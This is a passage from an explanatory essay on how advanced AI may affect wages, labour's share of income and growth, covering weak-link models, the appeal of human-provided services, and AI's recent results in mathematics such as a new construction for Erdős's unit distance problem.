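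Albrecht's point about taxes is stronger for the decades in between. Suppose savers insist on 4% after tax and the government takes half of the return. Firms then have to pay 8%, so they use fewer machines, and workers who still depend on machines earn less. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still respond by saving less. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth but think it worthwhile.

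### The human touch

Restrepo's most doubtful assumption is that, even in work where people want a person, a finite amount of compute can make up for the missing human touch, though that amount may be very large. He asks the reader to imagine an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. He argues that few people would insist on a human instead, or keep a sick child from a superhuman medical team because it lacked the human touch.

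This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. They add that output could still keep growing if AI did enough kinds of work, and people could keep the rest.

Labour's share depends on how spending changes as people get richer. If spectators spent a tenth of their income on human athletes however rich they became, the price of a match would rise without limit. Sport would then meet Restrepo's definition of bottleneck work, and compute could not do it, so labour's share could never fall much below a tenth. If people instead spent a roughly fixed sum on sport, its share of income would shrink, and Restrepo's conclusion would still hold. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that richer consumers shift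 their spending towards health care, entertainment and education. Restrepo's model cannot represent this shift because it assumes that people buy the same mix at every income.

Trammell and Patel need a weaker assumption than Restrepo does. They define full automation as every good having a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. People could still work, and some could be paid very well. Growth should follow, though Trammell thinks a steady supply of new kinds of goods might slow it.

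### Whether compute keeps growing, and when

Restrepo's other premise, that compute grows without limit, rests mainly on its past growth. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have improved faster, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, more compute would mean proportionally more spending. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that human workers would remain cheaper in many cases for decades even if the cost of automating the tasks halved every year. Some of their evidence that AI struggles with new kinds of problems dates from August 2025 and no longer describes the best systems.

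Forecasters have tried to put a date on something close to Restrepo's AGI. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a commercial AI that would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it came before 2039 and a 25% chance that it came after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Most of them had qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

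These dates look late. The same panel forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability. One model passed three hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. In 2025 the panel also gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or significantly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI's help in November 2026. Among other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

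The panel's question also covers less than Restrepo's AGI, since it leaves out physical work, and neither date is a forecast of how quickly firms would adopt the technology. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists expected the US economy to be growing only 3.5% a year by 2050 in that case, against 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62%, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the wealth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about 2050 mostly because they had different views on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

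## The view that unautomated tasks keep people valuable

Restrepo describes an economy in which AI can already do all the work that growth requires. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, focus more on how long it would take to reach that point. They argue that as long as some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit what the economy can produce, and the people who do them remain scarce and valuable.

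The idea is older than today's AI. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold. As Conversable Economist recounts, the accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of development, in which the weakest step limits the whole process. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, automation spreads at a set pace, and growth is held back by tasks that are hard to improve, which they called bottlenecks and Charles Jones and Tonetti now call weak links. Growth could still explode in the 2019 model if AI took over all the work of producing goods and ideas.

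### Nine free tasks out of ten

Jones and Tonetti write total output, Y, as

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task that becomes unlimited adds nothing to the sum in brackets. At an elasticity of one half the exponent is −1, and the formula becomes the one from the design and building example, 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …).

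Suppose a laboratory's research consists of ten equally costly tasks, such as reading earlier work, writing code and running experiments, and it does 10 units of each. Its output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/units across the tasks. Ten terms of 1/10 add up to 1, so output is 1. If AI makes nine of the tasks free and unlimited while the laboratory still does 10 units of the tenth, the nine terms shrink to zero and output rises to 1 / (1/10), or 10. Output cannot rise beyond this tenfold increase, however good AI becomes at the nine tasks.

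| AI makes nine of the ten tasks | Research output | Share of income paid for the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| No more plentiful | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times as plentiful | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times as plentiful | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) says that how much AI speeds up a field of research depends on the share of the research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The table varies only AI's productivity. Making AI ten times as productive at nine of the ten tasks multiplies output by 5.3, but the next tenfold improvement doesn't even double it. After that, even a modest speed-up of the tenth task would raise output more than unlimited further progress on the other nine.

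The example assumes that the researchers who did the nine tasks don't move to the tenth. If they all moved and were equally good at it, the laboratory would do ten times as much of the tenth task, and its output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, which is still a finite increase.

Making tasks that account for a share s of total costs unlimited multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), again assuming that nobody moves. Charles Jones applies this to software, which is 2% of GDP. An infinite amount of software would make the economy about 2% richer at an elasticity (σ) of one half, and less than 1% richer at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also suppose that AI does half of all paid work, roughly what people could do remotely on a computer, with infinite productivity. That work accounts for a third of GDP, yet GDP rises by only 18%. Conversable Economist describes a similar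 calculation from Charles Jones's 2026 article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, a figure that fits an elasticity of 0.2.

The results are small because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. At an elasticity of 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple GDP. Jones and Tonetti base their lower value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly give estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. The argument is reasonable, but the studies measured older machines, and nobody yet knows whether AI will fit the same pattern.

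### Who earns the money

The last column of the table shows the effect on pay. With an elasticity below one, a task that becomes plentiful gets so cheap that buyers spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on the scarce task. In the example, the people doing the tenth task start with a tenth of the income and end with all of an income ten times as large, so their pay rises a hundredfold. The people who did the other nine tasks earn nothing from research unless they can learn the tenth.

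Jones and Tonetti use computing as their real-world example. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. But the share of US private business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computers has fallen faster than their use has grown. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

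Although computing's share of income shrank, labour's share didn't grow, because the share going to capital of all kinds in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. In Jones and Tonetti's account, capital's share falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, as happened with computing, and rises when machines take over new tasks. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023.

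Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can cancel out, so that labour's share stays steady while automation continues. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they gather data on it. In that model, the spread of machines to new tasks has the larger effect even with an elasticity below one, so capital's share grows. Weak links therefore protect the pay of people whose tasks machines have not reached, but labour's total share depends on how fast machines reach new tasks.

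The same distinction applies within jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Charles Jones explains this by noting that radiologists do more than read scans. If AI does three quarters of the tasks in a job, the remaining quarter can become more valuable and pay can rise. By contrast, Jones expects Uber drivers' pay to fall, because a self-driving car does everything the driver did.

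### How fast machines have taken over tasks

To estimate how fast weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. Official statistics don't record this. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they had it list 100 or more tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today and that a person could in principle do. They then had it estimate, for one year in each decade, the share of each task that machines did, and averaged the answers.

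By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 2% of the tasks that people still did, and about 4% in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. They calculated that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

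The calculation assumes that machines first take over the tasks at which people are slow and expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are hard for machines.

In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. By March they had cut their estimate of the gap between machines and people from at least 5 points a year to at least 3. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and their results would no longer support the claim that automation drove most past growth. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

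### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti then use their model to simulate the future, including the feedback loop between research and automation. In the simulations, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. They run two cases, one based on the record of US private business and the other on that of the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
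|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2% now, 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income means that the model breaks down as growth accelerates, and nobody expects income to actually become infinite. Jones and Tonetti see the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

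The forecasts have changed with each version. The January version forecast income 19% above trend in 2060 and had no computer-industry case. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde put infinite income about two centuries away. The March version added the faster case, in which income becomes infinite around 2060. Charles Jones's May slides show income about 15% above trend in 2060 in the slow case.

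Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fast case now reaches 13% by 2040, higher than before, and that the elasticity is 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower elasticity makes weak links more restrictive and should by itself slow growth, so other assumptions presumably changed too.

How quickly growth accelerates depends on how strongly research and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ (phi). Above one, growth explodes, and below one it settles at a steady rate. In the March version, Φ is roughly

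(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

Here 0.5% is how much they assume people improve at their tasks each year, 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3, and 3% is the economy's initial total growth rate. An automation rate of 1.7% a year, the figure for private business, makes Φ just under one, and growth then climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. A rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, makes Φ about two. Halving the private-business rate would put Φ below 0.6 and long-run growth at little more than 1% a year. A modest error in the ChatGPT estimates could therefore make the difference between very fast and slow long-run growth.

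The outcome for workers depends on the last few tasks, about which past data say little. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions:

- If about 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, and labour's share of income rises towards 100%.
- If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes and labour's share falls to zero, as it does in Restrepo's model.
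- If the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at around 36% and labour keeps the rest.

When AI continues past patterns, growth and wages look the same on all three paths for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from that data which path the economy was on.

### Removing the human step

A firm that cannot automate a task can sometimes reorganise its work so that nobody needs to do it. Email, for example, delivers messages without any letters to sort. A laboratory that needs a technician to carry samples between two machines can buy one machine that does both steps. Jones and Tonetti can treat such changes, like the satellite-guided tractor, as new ways to do an old task such as delivering a message. But the more broadly they define a task, the less we can infer from it about whether a particular person is still needed.

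Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that he expects firms to have strong incentives to direct innovation at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion. The high pay of people who do a scarce task is one of those incentives, so weak links partly undermine the protection they give those workers.

Some tasks that stay human may also matter little to growth. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people will probably still comfort dementia patients, rewire old buildings, run kindergarten classrooms, negotiate delicate business deals and play professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and thinks the rest would not hold back an expanding business empire. The formula makes every task essential, so it cannot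 represent an economy whose growth is not held back by kindergartens. Whether kindergartens are essential depends, as with human athletes, on how people's spending changes as they get richer.

A weak link could also be a resource rather than a person. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects things like energy to limit growth after 2030. Growth could then be as slow as Jones and Tonetti forecast, with the gains going to the owners of land and power stations. This seems to be the most serious problem for the view as a claim about pay, because the same formula would hold but workers would gain little.

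### Whether the past is a guide

The simulations extend trends from data that end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems could do much of what they do now. Coey thinks the method is reasonable for explaining past growth but unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to be different, because nothing in the model is specific to AI. It treats all ideas alike, so AI that improves AI has no special role. It also assumes that research will keep working the same way, although AI may make it easier to find and combine earlier work and to choose which hypotheses to test.

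Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment instead of population, easing the shortage of human labour. Coey also proposes letting people and machines share a task. In the model, each works alone, so better machines never make a person faster at the work only people can do. If AI did help with that work, growth would be faster and pay would rise faster, at least while people remained the limiting factor. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than modelling them.

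Coey criticised the January version, and the computer-industry case addresses part of that criticism. Bayesian Investor still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots could match a typical worker at general labour around the end of this decade. The post attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to that robot timeline, and suggests that their model would produce similar forecasts with the same assumptions. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

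The simulation in which machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year already looks much too slow for programming and mathematics. The weak-link argument, however, is about the slowest tasks, and many of those are physical. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a US military research agency's robot-car race in 2005. Robots still often fail at tasks that people find easy, so Bayesian Investor's date is bold. A robot boom in the 2030s would be enough, though, to make the slow simulation wrong.

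### After the last link

In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, Benjamin Jones argued that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can solve, and that people can protect well-paid work by concentrating on them. History supports this so far, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. In one of Jones and Tonetti's three cases, machines take over everything and labour's share of income falls to zero. Jones and Tonetti do not claim to know which case is right.

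Pay could also drop before AI automates the last task, as it does in Korinek and Suh's simulations. In the laboratory example, the people doing the tenth task earn a hundred times their old pay until AI learns it, and then only what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

If Moravec's paradox holds, the last tasks left to people will mostly be things nearly everyone can do, such as handling objects and looking after people. That would spread the gains widely, but it would do little for scientists and engineers whose pay depends on rare skills. Charles Jones expects the effects of AI to take about 30 years rather than five, and to be larger than those of the internet. Jones adds that work is the main thing many people have to sell, and that if this changes, rich countries may need to redistribute more than they do now.

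## The view that buyers will want human work

Charles Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep the tasks that machines cannot do, but other economists think people will keep some tasks that machines can do well, because buyers want a person to do them.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economics professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects what he calls the relational sector to remain a substantial part of rich economies even if machines can make most other things. In this sector, a person's involvement is part of what the buyer pays for. Imas's opening example is Starbucks. Coffee is easy to mechanise, and over several years the company automated more of the work and tried to run its cafes with fewer people. It then decided this had been a mistake and started hiring more baristas. Its chief executive partly credited handwritten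 notes on cups and better seats for customers staying longer. The example illustrates the relational sector, but one company's change of mind is thin evidence.

### From cheap goods to new jobs

The argument is that AI will make standard goods cheap, raising people's real incomes. People would then spend a growing share of their income on things in which a person's involvement matters, and jobs would shift toward providing them.

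Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on standard goods and $10,000 on human services (restaurants, lessons and care). If AI halves the price of standard goods, the household can buy the same goods and have $20,000 left over. If it spends half of that on more standard goods and half on human services, it gets 50% more standard goods, but their share of its budget falls from 80% to 60%, and its spending on human services doubles.

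About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat more than they did then. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and workers moved to manufacturing and later to services. This is good evidence that money and workers leave a sector that becomes very productive, but weaker evidence that they move towards human contact, because many of those workers went to factories, whose products people buy without caring who made them.

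Two effects drove that shift. The price effect, which also appears in Jones and Tonetti's model, moves a larger share of spending to whatever has become relatively expensive. The income effect comes from people getting richer, and its strength depends on income elasticity, which is how fast spending on a good grows relative to income. A good with an income elasticity above one takes a rising share of the budget as incomes grow.

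Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model that separates the two. In simplified form, the ratio of spending on services to spending on manufactures is

k × (relative price of services)^(1−σ) × (real income)^((1−σ)(εₛ−εₘ))

where k is a constant, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the sectors, and εₛ and εₘ measure how strongly income raises demand for services and for manufactures. With made-up values of one half for σ and 1 for the gap between εₛ and εₘ, doubling the relative price of services raises the ratio by about 40%, while quadrupling real income doubles it.

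Many earlier models assumed that the income effect fades as people get richer. Comin and colleagues found no sign that it does in household surveys from the United States and India, or in postwar data from 39 countries. This finding matters for Imas's argument, which is about people much richer than anyone in those surveys.

Imas cites an estimate, from a 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues, that income effects explain over 75% of shifts between sectors of the economy. In a 2020 draft, they put the share at over 73% of the movement of workers within countries that their model predicts, and in the published abstract they wrote only "the bulk". The economist Timo Boppart, using a different model and US data, found that income and prices mattered about equally. A larger problem for Imas is that the study's main analysis divides the economy into only farming, manufacturing and services. Services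 include therapy, but also online banking and software. The estimate is therefore evidence that richer people buy more services, and Imas has to show separately that they will want people to provide them.

Household spending gives some evidence that demand for human work rises with income. In the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. Imas reports that the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Some of that money buys things other than human attention, since college tuition also pays for a qualification. Joachim Hubmer's data also show richer households buying more labour-intensive goods, although Trammell objects that new kinds of machine-made goods could cancel the effect over time.

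### Reasons to want a person

To explain why this demand would keep growing, Imas starts from the French thinker René Girard's idea that people want things partly because other people want them. People stop wanting coats once they have enough, but they can always want more of what others lack. Imas and Kristof Madarasz tested this by telling some participants that a randomly chosen group would be unable to get a product. Willingness to pay roughly doubled, although the product was the same and the participants were anonymous. In a separate experiment, being one of a kind added less value to art prints when AI had been involved.

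The desire for exclusivity explains demand for a tailored suit or an original painting better than demand for a nurse, since patients rarely value a nurse for being unavailable to others. Exclusivity doesn't require human labour either, because a beach house is also exclusive. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas put more weight on a preference for empathy and connection with another person.

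Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, adds that buyers can want the effort itself. Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, relays Krier's example of a person who takes 40 hours to make something a robot could make in four seconds. Those hours are a waste to a buyer who cares only about the object, but they are the reason a buyer who values the process would pay. Krier also notes that a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* does not lower the price of the original.

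In *What will remain for people to do* (2025), the economist Daniel Susskind classifies these reasons and others. He assumes that machines can do all economically useful tasks more productively than people, and asks why people might still do some of them.

| Why people would keep the work | Example | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage: machines have better uses | Lionel Messi should play football even if he is also the world's fastest knitter | The work may pay too little to live on |
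| Preference: buyers like a person to do it | Hand-tailored suits, chess, comfort for the dying | Tastes change, or machines become too good to turn down |
| Morality: people think a person ought to do it | Sentencing a criminal, firing a weapon | People may start to care more about results |

Susskind's preference category includes several motives. One is aesthetic, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the fact that a man painted the ceiling. Another is achievement, which Thompson and colleagues saw in sport. Chess is more popular than it has been for decades, even though computers have beaten the best players since 1997.

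Empathy is the reason for wanting human work that matters most for employment, and Susskind thinks professionals exaggerate its importance. Accountants used to offer a personal touch, but many clients mainly wanted to file their taxes and switched to software. Susskind distinguishes understanding a person's feelings, which AI can often do better than people, from sharing them, on which he thinks AI has made no progress. A patient who wants good advice and a kind tone may be content with a machine, but a dying patient who wants somebody to share their feelings cannot get that from a machine unless it can feel.

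Susskind doubts that any of these preferences is absolute. Like Restrepo, he does not expect people to keep insisting on a human doctor if machines become good enough. He thinks people might even come to prefer art by AI, because it would astonish them that a machine could draw on the whole of human experience. Moral objections would last longest among people who think a human must decide regardless of the outcome, but he expects very capable machines to test that conviction too.

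### Which jobs, and how many

Imas's list extends well beyond the arts to nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, fitness instructors, and hotel and restaurant staff, as well as potential new jobs such as certifying where a product came from. He answers the objection that not everyone can be an artist by saying that the job is to make a product feel as if one person made it for another. He expects jobs such as prompt engineering and monitoring AI systems to be temporary.

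By Imas's count, education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, a little under a third of all workers. The figure covers whole sectors, so it includes people customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks. In the interview with Patel, Imas gave a stricter definition based on tasks. Doctors spend much of their day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies, and AI could take over that work. A doctor's job would count as relational if patients would pay more to have a person deliver the diagnosis and support them. Economists could measure this by asking people what they would pay with and without the human step, but Imas said nobody has collected the data.

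Even a job that passes this test might employ fewer people. If AI did nine tenths of a doctor's work, each doctor could see ten times as many patients. Unless patients made ten times as many visits, there would be work for fewer doctors.

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington policy group, collected cases of jobs that survived the machines built to do them. His essay, *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, begins with the player piano of 1895, which needed no pianist, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. More than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850, despite more than a century of recorded music. A reader replied that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person. Ozimek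 also acknowledges that cinema musicians lost their work when films acquired sound.

Restaurants are a better test, because waiting tables is an ordinary job. Tablets that let diners order and pay reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013, and thousands of other restaurants have added them since. The United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasts show their number falling by only 1% over a decade. Expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets. But tablets cannot carry plates or clear tables, so some waiters have kept their jobs because machines could not do all of the work, as Jones and Tonetti would expect.

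Ozimek argues that the human touch is a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise, though he says evidence is hard to find. Imas's argument requires a stronger condition. If income doubles and spending on waiters rises by half, table service is a normal good, but its share of the budget falls by a quarter. The relational sector grows as a share of the economy only if its income elasticity is above one or its prices rise relative to everything else.

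Prices may well shift spending towards human work, through an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A music teacher gives no more lessons an hour than in 1900, so lessons become expensive compared with goods that machines make ever more cheaply. Governments usually treat this as a problem for school and hospital budgets. Imas sees it as a benefit here, because a growing share of spending goes to work that people do.

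Imas claims that demand for human work will keep labour's share of income well above zero, not that the share will rise or even hold steady. A great deal of income may go to land, energy and compute, and a cafe has to pay for its rent and machines as well as its baristas. If relational goods made up 40% of all spending and half of that went to workers, these jobs alone would keep labour's share at 20% of income, much less than American workers receive now but much more than the near-zero share in Restrepo's model.

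### Who could pay, and who would compete

The household in the example kept its $50,000 income. If its earners lost their jobs to AI, cheaper goods would help them, but they would have little to spend on restaurants and lessons. The chain therefore depends on who receives the income from automated production, and Imas says little about that in the essay.

A *Financial Times* column reprinted in The Irish Times (2026) warned that if the gains went to a small group, many people could end up competing to please it, which would be much less pleasant than buying crafts from one another. Pay would depend on how many workers moved into these jobs. If spending on human services doubled while the number of people providing them tripled, revenue per worker would fall by a third. Imas told Patel about a milder precedent, the slow automation of telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, when the operators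 who lost their jobs mostly found other work at lower pay. The column also noted that buyers often cannot tell human work from AI work, so AI imitations could undercut people even where buyers prefer human work.

Very rich people also spend only a small part of their wealth. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg pays martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares, where it can finance data centres. If owners of capital received 80% of all income, reinvested three quarters of it and spent half of the rest on human services, that spending would come to 10% of the economy. Imas replied that returns on capital would fall once it was plentiful, and that owners would then consume more. He added that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and built libraries to get it. Patel thought a few people who only wanted to accumulate wealth would be enough to keep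 consumption low, and Imas had no answer to this.

The LessWrong post *And once they take our jobs* reports that Krier expects a "cyborg era", in which people working with AI achieve more than AI alone, to last 10 to 20 years. After that, employment would rest largely on jobs that require a human being by definition. The post accepts that some demand for those jobs would remain, but disputes that it could come close to employing everyone, given who would have money to spend and what AI would offer instead. It also predicts rising unemployment in the second half of the cyborg era, as AI takes over new tasks faster than people can retrain for them. This prediction seems right, since training a nurse, for example, takes years.

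Ozimek's answer is redistribution. If AI makes the country much richer, the government can tax the gains and spread them, and millions of better-off households will then buy more meals out and personal training. He would add a wage subsidy. For example, if customers would pay a potter only $9 an hour, a $6 subsidy would raise the potter's pay to $15. The subsidy works only if there is some demand for the work, which is why the human touch matters to his case. He calls spreading income a political challenge, not an economic one, but that does not make it easy. Until income is redistributed, demand for human work does not by itself guarantee most people a good living.

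### Countries that export standard goods

Imas limits his argument to rich countries. Many poorer countries rely on exporting standard goods. If rich countries can make those goods at home with robots, the exporting countries lose their customers before they are rich enough to support a large relational sector. They could sell some handmade goods and holidays to foreigners, but care and teaching usually require the worker and the customer to be in the same place.

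Imas told Patel that economists had neglected this question. He could also imagine a better outcome, in which poor countries use AI to skip stages of development, much as Nigerians took up mobile banking faster than Germans did. Trammell recommended that these countries start buying shares in the companies likely to gain, perhaps through a national investment fund, because even small savings could buy a great deal once machine-made goods became very cheap. Patel doubted it would be so simple, since a few firms might take most of the gains and Nigeria probably owns little of those firms.

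## What AI has discovered and invented so far

The four views rest partly on different guesses about what AI can create, and there are now enough results to test them. Most are in mathematics, where AI went from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months. Natural science has fewer confirmed results because new ideas there have to pass laboratory tests. In engineering, some of the most impressive results reproduce existing programs.

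### The run of results in mathematics

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known answers, so this did not mean that AI could do research, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out. Early attempts on open problems brought modest gains. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error, on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on 36 and improved it slightly on 23.

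Much bigger results followed in 2026. Many came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

| 2026 | Result | Found by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | OpenAI model | Mathematicians, by hand |
| September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down | OpenAI model | Lean |
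| October | Full or partial solutions to 372 open problems | OpenAI model | Lean for 42% of them |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Lean, with several independent checkers |

The October release is the best guide to how often AI succeeds, because OpenAI gave the number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. An average result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated to cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much people steered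 the others.

OpenAI said that an earlier batch of ten results cost under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four. AI solved some of the 32 recent problems alone, and people who relied heavily on it solved the others. Ranking by mentions favours famous, clearly stated questions, so the count measures progress on problems that people had already posed.

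Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 21% in the October release. AI therefore doesn't seem to rely mostly on counterexamples, which may be easier for it than proofs because a single exception refutes a claim about all numbers and a machine can search for exceptions tirelessly.

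### Points one unit apart

The May result is worth examining closely because mathematicians have analysed it in detail and its main idea needs little background. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives about one such pair per point. A square grid with the same spacing gives about two, because each point inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

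Erdős saw that a grid has more pairs of points one unit apart if you choose a longer distance and shrink the grid until that distance is one unit. At a distance of √5, each point has eight neighbours, because you can go one step in one direction and two in the other (1² + 2² = 5). Each time you multiply the 5 by another suitable prime, the number of neighbours doubles.

| Distance in the original grid | Neighbours of each point | Pairs per point |
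|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| √5 | 8 | 4 |
| √(5 × 13) | 16 | 8 |
| √(5 × 13 × 17) | 32 | 16 |

The suitable primes get bigger, so to fit the longer distance, the grid needs 13 times as many points for one doubling of the pairs per point, 17 times as many for the next, and then 29 and 37 times as many. The number of pairs per point keeps rising, but more and more slowly compared with the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts believed it.

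OpenAI (2026) announced a better arrangement. Primes such as 5 are useful because they split into factors once you allow the square root of minus one: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Mathematicians also work with larger number systems, called number fields, which add other roots. OpenAI's model used a sequence of ever larger number fields in which the same few primes keep splitting into more factors. There are therefore always enough suitable primes, and each doubling of neighbours multiplies the number of points needed by roughly the same factor. A grid built from such numbers has many dimensions, and projecting it onto a flat surface gives the arrangement.

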